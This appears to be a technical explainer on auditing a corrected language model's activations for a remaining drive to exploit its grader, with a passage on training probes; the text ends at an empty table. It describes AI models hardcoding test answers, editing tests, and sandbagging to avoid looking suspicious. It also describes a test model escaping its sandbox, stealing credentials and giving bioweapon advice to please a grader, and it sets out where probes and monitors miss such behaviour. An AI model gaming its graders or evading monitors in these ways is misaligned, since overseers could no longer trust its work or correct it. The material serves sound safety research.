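# Auditing a language model's internals for a remaining drive to exploit its grader

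## Why a corrected model's good behaviour does not settle the question

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After it has learned to do this from a large body of writing, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader can be a suite of software tests, a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained, for example on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict how good an output is. A grader rarely captures the whole of the intended goal, so a model can get a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Developers who catch a model doing this retrain it. An internal audit then examines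 the numbers the retrained model computes while it works, looking for signs of a residual objective, which is a disposition to exploit the grader that has survived retraining.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the safety report that accompanies the release) describes a case of reward hacking. When the model worked as a coding agent and had failed several times to find a general solution, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected. For example, if a function should compute the nth prime number and the tests check that it gives 11 for 5 and 29 for 10, such code returns those values for 5 and 10 and nothing useful for any other number. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly followed repeated failures. After automated classifiers detected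 it in the training transcripts, Anthropic adjusted the training and reported a significant reduction in typical use, though it called its measures partial.

Special-casing is one of several known exploits in coding. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also lists editing or deleting the tests and exiting early with a success status, and notes that training reinforces these exploits just as it would reinforce a real solution. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family whose grader did not detect changes to the unit tests. By the end of training, the model was hacking about 80% of the time.

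### Three explanations for a vanished exploit

If retraining a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet had eliminated special-casing on every task the developer tried, the disposition to special-case might really be gone. The model would then try to solve the task rather than just pass the tests, wherever it was used.

The disposition may also survive in situations that nobody tested. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training directly on the situations used in an evaluation can suppress misbehaviour there, but that the improvement might not carry over to others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful and harmless answers. The corrected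 model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. With an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without the instruction.

That effect is small, about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). The gap was far wider when the harmful and harmless examples formed a single training set. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction and less than 0.4% without it. The first experiment is closer to the case of a model that developers catch and then correct, but neither experiment concerned the exploitation of tests. Dubiński and colleagues show that a corrected model can still misbehave when a cue is present, but they don't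 establish how often this happens in a corrected reward hacker. The cue can be mundane. Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased mostly after repeated failures, so tasks easy enough to solve at the first attempt might have shown no special-casing even before the correction.

A third possibility is that the model still selects answers by what is likely to score well, and retraining has changed only its estimate, so that the exploit now seems likely to be penalised. The model would then return to special-casing, or move to another exploit, wherever that estimate came out differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, raise this possibility as a reason why ordinary alignment training may be less effective than it looks. Their evidence, which is indirect and which they call preliminary, is a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in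 which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Penalising some hacks can leave others in place, even in a model too simple to represent its grader in much detail. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy tasks, a model of 135 million parameters and a monitor that flags some hacks and overlooks others. Penalising the flagged hacks failed to suppress the kind that the monitor overlooked. The researchers had tuned the tasks until this happened, so the result shows only that it can happen. But developers of large models also overlook exploits. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, an agent that screened coding environments for weaknesses found many exploit paths that the developers had not observed in training and that their clean-up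 procedures did not cover. A disposition to hack can also spread beyond the task in which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to hack in a small coding testbed also hacked in more realistic settings.

These explanations lead to different behaviour only in some situations.

| What the model meets | The disposition is gone | It survives in untested situations | The model expects a penalty |
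|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks that the developer used to check the correction | General solution | General solution | General solution |
| A task that shares a feature with the original training which those checks lacked | General solution | Special-casing, if the feature is the right one | General solution, as long as a penalty still seems likely |
| A convincing sign that the grader no longer penalises special-casing | General solution | General solution, unless the sign happens to be a cue | Special-casing |

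A tester can try to create the situations in the lower two rows. For the middle row, the tester has to guess the feature from among everything peculiar to the original training. For the last row, the sign has to be convincing, and capable models are often suspicious. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model treats a stated grader preference as a trap. In one, GPT-5.5 interpreted the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style. They picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

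Better behavioural tests reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which means that any pass is cheating. Frontier models of the time cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. If a corrected model passes none of these tasks, that is evidence in its favour. But a model that still had the drive to exploit its grader would get the same score if it recognised the tasks as a test for cheating and expected to be penalised.

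### How identical behaviour can have different aims

This problem predates language models. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked correct on their training data. When a grader scores a model's output, the corresponding shortcut is to exploit the scoring process.

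For an input x, let i(x) be the action the developers intend and g(x) the action the grader scores highest. Suppose one model outputs i(x) and another outputs its best estimate of g(x). The second model is reward-seeking, meaning it chooses actions because it expects them to score well. Wherever g(x) = i(x) and the estimate is right, the two models produce the same output and receive the same score. Reinforcement learning works through differences in score, so training on those inputs cannot turn the reward-seeking model into the one that outputs i(x).

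A reward-seeker would reveal itself on inputs where g(x), the action the grader scores highest, differs from i(x), the intended action. Training on these inputs would not remove the reward-seeking, because the grader scores the wrong action higher. Developers therefore repair the grader so that it catches special-casing. On the repaired tasks, g(x) = i(x), so a competent reward-seeker stops special-casing just as an honest model would, and observers can no longer use those tasks to tell the two apart.

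*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects for motives, argues that a model's aim matters even when its behaviour is good, because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It compares a model that pursues reward, a model that plays along with training to gain power later, and a model with a set of habits that happened to score well, such as hardcoding test cases. All three would exploit the grader in training when they could. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to score as they became available, whereas the model with the set of habits is unlikely to produce a strategy that training never rewarded. The argument is based on reasoning, not experiment, and the essay concedes that it leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection, which might matter more than anything it includes.

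The difference between reward hacking and reward-seeking affects what an auditor can hope to find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker to skip difficult tests. This is reward hacking, but the model may do it out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, can behave perfectly as long as good behaviour scores best.

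Behaviour can still be useful evidence. If researchers can change what a model believes about its grader without the model noticing a test, the two aims lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues used this to measure reward-seeking in training checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3. Their method requires retraining copies of the model, and they say it describes reward-seeking only on the kind of task they tested.

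### What access to the internals adds, and what it assumes

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. White-box access includes the model's internals, so the auditor can also record activations and alter them to see how the output changes. For example, the auditor can record the activations at a middle layer when the model reads a line of test code that demands the answer 11, and compare them with those for a line that demands nothing.

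The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is an unreliable guide to whether they are exploiting a grader, though it is simpler to read than their activations. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer. Among the cases where the clue switched the model's answer to the one it pointed to, Anthropic counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged the clue. When the clue was grader code that gave the answer away, the acknowledgement score was 0.00 on both question sets, against averages of 0.30 and 0.19 over all six kinds of clue. Activations can contain information that the written reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned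 grading.

The search can find a residual objective only if the disposition leaves a trace in the activations, the trace appears on the inputs the auditor runs, and the auditor's tool can detect it.

An internal audit can find a drive only if the drive leaves a trace in the model, which is easy to overlook because words like "aim" and "motive" suggest a corresponding object inside it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" to mean a description of a model's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, and explicitly does not claim that the model contains a matching mechanism. A model that seeks reward presumably has to represent something about what is rewarded, but one that skips difficult tests out of habit may represent only that the test is difficult. In that case, an auditor looking for thoughts about the grader would correctly find none, even though the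 model still cheats.

Activations exist only for text that the model processes. If special-casing starts after the fifth failed attempt, recordings of first attempts may contain no sign of it. Anthropic found a similar problem in 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The flaws were recklessness and biased reasoning, not exploitation of a grader, but an auditor's choice of inputs limits a search for any disposition.

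The same assessment also shows the limits of the tools available. Anthropic first concluded from the models' written reasoning that they carried out the attacks because they believed they were in a simulation, but later judged that claim too strong. Activations weakly suggested that some of Claude Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. This added to the evidence from the text but fell well short of establishing what the model believed.

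Auditors can check whether a tool detects a disposition by trying it on a test model, which researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Højmark and colleagues, for example, trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and then checked that their measurement picked out the right one. In a blind audit, the people searching for the flaw do not know what it is. One team might train a model to special-case tests whenever a file has a certain name, then give it to a second team that knows only that something may be wrong. The second team's success or failure is better evidence of how well a method works than a demonstration by people who knew where to look.

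### The order of work

An auditor first states the target, because detecting reasoning about the grader takes a different detector from detecting a habit of skipping tests. The auditor then builds detectors for that target, and afterwards searches the activations more openly for signs that nobody thought to define in advance. A detector's response shows only a correlation, so the auditor next alters the suspected signal and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Blind audits of test models show how often the procedure finds a flaw that is really there. The auditor also runs the procedure on the checkpoint from before the correction. That checkpoint did exploit its tests, so if the procedure finds nothing in it, finding nothing in the corrected model is little reassurance. The auditor interprets the results last, because the weight of an empty result depends on how the earlier steps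 turned out.

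## Deciding what the audit is looking for

An auditor looking for a remaining drive to exploit the grader could be looking for any of four things. The model may have a stored exploit routine, such as a habit of hardcoding the values that tests expect. It may represent its grader, meaning that its activations carry information about who or what will score the output. It may reason about how to exploit the grader. Or it may follow a general policy of choosing whatever scores well. These leave different traces on different inputs, and each resembles something harmless that would set off the same detector.

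### Four targets and their lookalikes

A stored exploit routine links a situation to a cheat, as in the model that always adds a skip marker to difficult tests. The auditor should expect one signal for the situation (this test is hard, or this is the fifth failure) and another for the cheat as the model begins to write it. These signals need not include any representation of a grader, and they appear only on inputs that contain the trigger, such as transcripts with repeated failures. A harmless model could look similar because it writes the same kind of code for a good reason. For example, a programmer may want a lookup table, or may ask the model to skip a test because the server the test needs is offline.

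Almost any capable model should represent the grader whenever the input contains test files, scoring rules or a task that looks like a training exercise, so finding this representation is only weak evidence of anything bad. In the discussion of Jan Betley's essay *RL creates split personas* (2026), one participant compares the representation to a student's knowledge that a certain way of writing out the solution earns marks, and expects some of it even in models that have had no reinforcement learning. Anthropic found unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, but this alone does not show that the model was exploiting anything. A model can even think about oversight at length and then act against the grader's preferences.

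Reasoning about how to exploit the grader goes further, because the model works out what the grader fails to check. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor would look for activations that represent the grader together with either a gap in its checks or concealment, before the model acts. The inputs need a weakness that the model can discover, and preferably an honest solution that is hard to reach. Two harmless cases can look similar. One is a model whose job is to find such weaknesses, like the agent that Xiaomi used to screen its coding environments. The other is a model that notices an exploit and decides against it, which can be distinguished from a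 cheat only by its next action.

A model is reward-seeking in the full sense if it has a general policy of choosing what scores well. In a simple example with no test suite to exploit, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray-looking block of metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Inside the model, such a policy would appear as a representation of what the grader prefers. This representation would change with the evidence about those preferences and would determine the model's choices across many kinds of task. A single recording cannot show this, so the auditor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in what the grader prefers, and must then alter the representation to see whether the choice changes too. A harmless model can look similar if it serves the user but treats the grader's preferences as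 a clue to what the user wants. For example, if it learns that a grader rewards short functions, it may write them because it thinks the user likes them.

A detector for thoughts about the score would miss some related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that wants high reinforcement for each individual action, unlike an ordinary reward-seeker, which wants a high score on the whole episode. It also describes an AI that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. A model may also please its grader only to protect some other goal, for example to avoid being modified. The definition Højmark and colleagues use includes this case and does not separate it from a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake, because the two behave alike under oversight.

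### Measuring whether behaviour follows the grader

The odd-number example is a single transcript that the researchers picked by hand. In a study published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the policy systematically by altering what a model believed about its grader and counting how often its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers instilled the new belief through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. They did not put the belief in the prompt, because it was often implausible (for instance, that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of loop) and capable models are suspicious of such statements. They first described a fictional world in which the claim holds, and a language model extracted facts from the description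 and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study then trained on these documents in the same way it had earlier trained on ordinary text. The documents describe only what the grader or some other party prefers. They do not show AI models following the preference, because the model under study could then copy the behaviour without caring about the grader.

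Early trials that tested one party's preference at a time failed. The researchers gave a test model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A shift towards the grader's preference would be just as ambiguous, since the model might have inferred that users share it. The researchers therefore made the method contrastive by setting the grader against an opponent with the opposite preference. The opponent was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU regulation that served as a control.

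Let f be a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and let ¬f be an ordinary loop that does the same job. One copy of the model learns that the grader G rewards f while the opponent D prefers ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's programs that contain f, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

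If the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model favours the opponent, and near zero if it ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. Rates that start close to 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting and averaging over tasks.

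They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. In an honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, which means the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

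The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion accounts for little of the 87%. The other copy, however, became honest once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. This result should worry the auditor of a corrected model, since a model that keeps its promise 91% of the time may do so because it expects honesty to score well. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents simply made honesty more salient, which is a reason to compare the two copies with each other and not with the original model.

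The same trend appeared on neutral questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever other party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task, but smaller and mixed on two of the other evaluations. All of these results come from one training run.

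The gpt-oss-120b test models show how far to trust the measurement. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users on short Python tasks. The version trained to please users correctly showed a gap towards users on those tasks, but it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three evaluations. The researchers blame the test model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favours the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. The gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original. An auditor who saw only the final gap would have concluded that this model mildly favours the grader, and would have needed the original to see which way training had pushed it.

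Redwood Research supplied two more test models, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over the three opponents rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacker. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had changed this model less deeply. The synthetic documents never mention editing test files, so a stored exploit routine cannot easily explain why the hackers also follow the grader on style. Training them to hack seems to have strengthened a more general policy. Retraining that only stopped the edits to test files might leave that policy in place, although Højmark and colleagues did not test a corrected hacker.

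The researchers concede that the method does not measure reward-seeking in absolute terms. It compares the grader's influence with that of a chosen opponent, and something they did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, might influence the model more than either. They also had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the results became reliable, so on an unfamiliar model a gap near zero could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the new belief never took hold. Models sometimes recalled the belief when asked about it directly but failed to use it in a task, and the researchers suspect that complex tasks make this worse.

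The method uses only behaviour, but it could still help an audit of the model's internals. It produces two copies of a model that differ mainly in what they believe about the grader. An auditor could use these copies to test whether a detector responds to the grader's preferences. If it does, its readings on the two copies should differ in line with those beliefs.

### What Hacker-Opus implies for the choice of inputs

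In 2026 Anthropic took an early reinforcement learning checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it on 80 production environments (training tasks, each with its own setting and grader) that it knew were exploitable. It called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. In one simulation it did so even after describing the infrastructure as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack in the same exercises, so the added training is the likely cause.

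Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was salient, or when the highest-scoring action was also the one an aligned model would take. The researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong. A passage from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted by a participant in the discussion of Betley's essay, describes a model that takes whatever action it believes will earn a high reward in the current episode. The model's awareness of graders and evaluations was significantly elevated, but it did not appear to know about its own tendency to hack, so asking it would not have helped.

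A broad sample of ordinary requests is therefore poor input for this kind of audit. If Hacker-Opus is a guide, the inputs need an obvious grader. They also need a conflict between what scores well and what the developers want if the audit is to expose the disposition through behaviour. That conflict may be less necessary when auditors read activations, because a model can represent its grader even when it does the right thing. But auditors still need it to tell harmless awareness of the grader from harmful use of it. Anthropic deliberately gave Hacker-Opus a strong flaw, so the traces in a corrected model may well be fainter.

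An auditor could, for example, give the model four versions of a request for a function that computes the nth prime number. In two versions, the model is told that a script will run the tests and score the result. In the other two, it is told that the user included the tests only as an illustration. One version in each pair has correct tests, and the other has a faulty test that gives the fifth prime as 12, so code can pass only by special-casing that input. A representation of the grader should be stronger in the two scored versions, whether or not a test is faulty. A habit triggered by impossible tests should appear in both versions with the faulty test, scored or not. Reasoning about how to exploit the grader should be concentrated in the scored version with the faulty test. To look for a general policy, the auditor would also have to vary what the grader rewards, on tasks unrelated to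 passing tests.

The kind of grader may matter too. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports an experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts saying a script will verify the answer from prompts saying a human will evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian and more inclined to violent actions, and steering towards the human had the opposite effect. In a follow-up, steering away from a separate direction for human grading did not increase misalignment, which suggests that the harm comes from the model assuming an automated grader and not from the absence of a person. The researchers describe this as an early update and are unsure how to interpret it. Still, an auditor whose inputs mention only human reviewers could miss something that mentioning a script would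 bring out.

### One aim or several personas

Researchers disagree about what underlies the behavior of Hacker-Opus and the late o3 checkpoint. One possibility is that each model has a single aim of satisfying the grader, which it pursues wherever it can work out what the grader will reward. Betley argues for another possibility, based on Anthropic's persona selection model. In that model, a language model is like an author who can write a vast range of characters learned from its training texts, and the assistant that users talk to is one of those characters.

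In *RL creates split personas*, Betley proposes that reinforcement learning makes a model's choice of character depend on the context. An environment that rewards hacking teaches the model that hacking is acceptable, both in general and in situations like that one. Environments that do not reward hacking weaken or cancel the general lesson but leave part of the narrower one intact. The model might then behave well in ordinary conversation and cheat in complex coding tasks.

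A persona in this sense includes beliefs. If breaking into a real computer system were sometimes rewarded in training and never penalised, the model would learn to conclude that it was in a simulation, because it would gain nothing by concluding that the system was real and that it should stop. Betley suggests this as an explanation for one of the incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, in which the model took genuine certificate authorities as a sign of simulation because it did not recognise them. Such a model might give a sensible answer if asked directly whether the same environment looked real.

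Betley's main objection to the single aim is that it explains some conditional behaviour badly. Suppose developers train a model to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". If the model were always trying to please a grader, it would have to believe that some grader likes one-token answers about bananas, which Betley doubts. But Betley admits that the persona account doesn't explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning goes on. Betley's tentative answer is that "the grader would want this" is an all-purpose excuse that lets a mostly well-behaved model justify whatever training has rewarded. Betley gives this about a 30% chance of explaining the observed behaviour. If it is right, the reasoning about the grader that an auditor detects may be an excuse for the behaviour rather than its cause.

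A co-author of the study by Højmark and colleagues replied that the excuse is probably part of the explanation. But reasoning about graders seems to bring higher reward by the end of training, which would be enough to reinforce it. The co-author does not claim that pleasing the grader explains all bad behaviour, and is unsure what the persona account would have predicted differently in advance.

The contrastive experiments give some support to the single-aim account. After reading invented documents about what a grader likes, the late o3 checkpoint changed its coding style to match. A persona that had simply learned to cheat in certain settings would have no reason to do that. But the size of the effect varied between evaluations, which would also fit a disposition tied to context. Hacker-Opus behaved well where no grader was salient, which could mean either that the hacking persona was inactive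 or that a single grader-pleasing aim had no grader to please. In an essay with no new experiments, Betley calls the framing far from proven and allows that both accounts may be correct for different kinds of misbehaviour.

The two accounts lead to different expectations for an audit. If there is one aim, the auditor should find a representation of the grader's preferences that is active across many graded tasks. A detector built on coding tasks should also work on other tasks, such as graded essays, and weakening the representation should change the model's choices in both. If there are several personas, the detector may fail outside the context it came from, and the important signal may have little to do with a grader. It could be a conviction that everything is a simulation, for example. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a third view, in which much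 misbehaviour comes from drives and heuristics that the model then rationalises, with no coherent aim behind them. An auditor would then find triggers and habits, and any reasoning about the grader might not contribute to the behaviour.

The discussion of the essay includes two proposals for telling the single aim and the personas apart. In the first, researchers would take a model that is highly aware of graders and train it to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. They would then check whether its reasoning attributes the simple language to the grader's wishes. In the second, they would train in a behaviour that the model justifies by appeal to the grader, then ask the model what the grader wants. If it named the behaviour, that would suggest the model really uses the concept of what the grader prefers in a particular case.

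Until someone runs such experiments, an auditor should plan for both possibilities. The auditor should sample each important context separately, test each detector in a different context from the one it was built in, and treat a clean result in conversation as no evidence about agentic coding. The auditor should also record activations while the model works on the task. One participant in the discussion reports, from anecdotal evidence only, that models in the middle of cheating answer honestly when asked whether they are doing what they should. On the persona account, the question itself takes the model out of the context in which it cheats, so recordings from an interview could look clean even if the model returned to cheating afterwards.

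## Training a probe to detect reward exploitation

After choosing a target and inputs that should bring it out, an auditor builds a detector, usually a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether the model is exploiting its tests. Running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. But the probe may learn some other difference between the examples with exploitation and those without.

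### From labelled episodes to an alarm

The auditor starts by collecting episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, and labelling them exploitative or clean. The label should describe what the model did, whether or not it worked. A model that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to exploit its grader. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using code written by the open model Qwen3-8B. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploitative episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On tasks where the model could edit the tests, activation-based detectors ranked attempted exploits with an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65 when only successful exploits counted as positive examples, and at least 0.96 when every attempt counted.

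Exploitative and clean episodes should come from the same tasks. If all the cheating happened on hard problems, a probe could do well just by recognising hard problems. For the same reason, the auditor holds back whole problems for testing, not just individual episodes.

The auditor then chooses which activations to use. Jiang and colleagues recorded 22 of the model's 36 layers. At each layer they took the last token's activation and the average over all tokens, for both the whole answer and the code alone, which gave 88 candidates. An auditor normally chooses among candidates by training probes on some of the training problems and scoring them on the rest, which keeps the final test set out of the choice. This can fail when every candidate scores almost perfectly. In Jiang and colleagues' study, combining all 88 candidates beat combining the best 44 by less than 0.0001 in training, but on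 new problems the larger set had an AUC of 0.974 and the smaller one 0.989.

Let h be the list of activations at one layer and token. A logistic probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88, and if it is −2, p is 0.12. With y = 1 for an exploitative example and y = 0 for a clean one, training finds the w and b that minimise the sum of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] over all examples. Training usually also penalises large weights, to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. p is a score and not a reliable probability, because it depends on how common exploitation was in the training data, and exploitation is usually much rarer when the probe is used.

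An episode has many tokens, so the auditor has to pool their scores into one. Suppose an answer has 600 tokens, of which 12 hardcode an expected value and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.05. The mean over all tokens is 0.07, barely above the 0.05 of an answer with no exploit, while the mean of the eight highest scores is 0.95. Jiang and colleagues used the second method, which they call MultiMax, for their main activation probe. However, a few odd tokens can make the probe flag a clean episode.

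The alarm threshold should come from clean episodes that the probe has not trained on. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many this takes. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent clean episodes. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m episodes happened to miss the top-scoring share α of clean episodes, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the auditor needs

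m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

A false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 independent clean episodes (m = 59). A rate of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to support even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold for it.

The auditor also has to set the threshold for the unit that the alarm covers, whether that is a single check or a whole episode. If a probe checks an agent ten times in an episode and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate per episode must therefore set the threshold on scores pooled over whole episodes.

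Finally, the auditor tests the probe on kinds of exploits and environments that were absent from training. For example, a probe trained on edited test files should be tested on hardcoded answers, and a probe trained on short exercises should be tested on long agentic tasks. On the second case, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and conversations with many turns.

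### A probe that may recognise the adapter

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled each answer according to which model produced it. For each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, they trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless-looking tasks with answers that exploit the scoring method, and the control adapter on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

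The researchers recorded activations from the last four layers and converted them into features with sparse autoencoders. They reduced these features to a smaller set of numbers and trained a logistic classifier for each layer to tell the two adapters apart. At test time, they averaged the classifiers' probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and classified an answer as a hack if the average was at least 0.5. This threshold is conventional and does not limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

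They then tested the classifiers on adapters not used to train them, whose own training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. GPT-4o judged whether each answer exploited the scoring method. They measured the classifiers' agreement with GPT-4o by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of exploitative answers that are flagged). F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95 for these mixed adapters. For the adapters trained only on reward hacking, it was 0.90 for Falcon, 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen.

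These scores show that the activations carry information related to exploitation, but they don't show what the classifier detects. In its training data, all tokens from the hack adapter were labeled as hacking, including those in honest answers. The classifier could therefore be detecting any lasting difference between the adapters, such as a tendency to write in the style of one dataset. Both adapters answered identical prompts in the test, so the topic and format of the prompts can't explain the scores there, but a difference between the adapters unrelated to exploitation still could.

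The scores on the mixed adapters also do not show whether the monitor detects exploitation or just the adapter's style. The monitor's average score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking data, but a style detector would probably show the same trend. F1 also depends on how common exploitation is. If 80% of an adapter's answers were exploitative, a monitor that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.89. A better test would compare the monitor's scores on exploitative and honest answers from the same adapter to the same prompt.

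This ambiguity could help or mislead an auditor examining a corrected model. The auditor is looking for a disposition, so a signal that marks a model as having learned to hack might be useful even on its honest answers. But retraining could erase the style of the hacking data without removing the disposition, and the classifier would then give a low score only because the style had changed.

Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the timing of the signal depends on the model. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the score was highest near the start for Llama and rose towards the end for Qwen. An auditor who chose token positions on one model family and reused them on another could miss the strongest part of the signal.

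### A probe trained on behaviour

Jiang and colleagues avoided the adapter problem by labelling individual episodes from one model. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a competitive programming problem. In one version of the task it could rewrite both its solution and the test file, and in the other the test file was read-only. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files showed edited tests, hardcoded outputs, special-casing or some other way around the evaluation. It examined 136,900 of the 173,561 episodes. A rule labelled the rest clean because the solution failed the visible tests and the test file was unchanged. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

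The test set contained 315 problems that were absent from training. The researchers calculated the AUC separately for each of the 239 problems that had both exploitative and clean episodes, then averaged the results. A probe's average AUC therefore could not be raised by information about which problems were easy to exploit.

They compared their activation probe with several alternatives. For one, a self-report probe, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and classified the activations at that point. Others used only the text of the final files. The table also gives recall, the share of exploitative episodes detected, at a threshold meant to produce a 1% false alarm rate.

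| Detector | AUC within problems | Recall at 1% false alarms, all tasks | Recall at 1% false alarms, editable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
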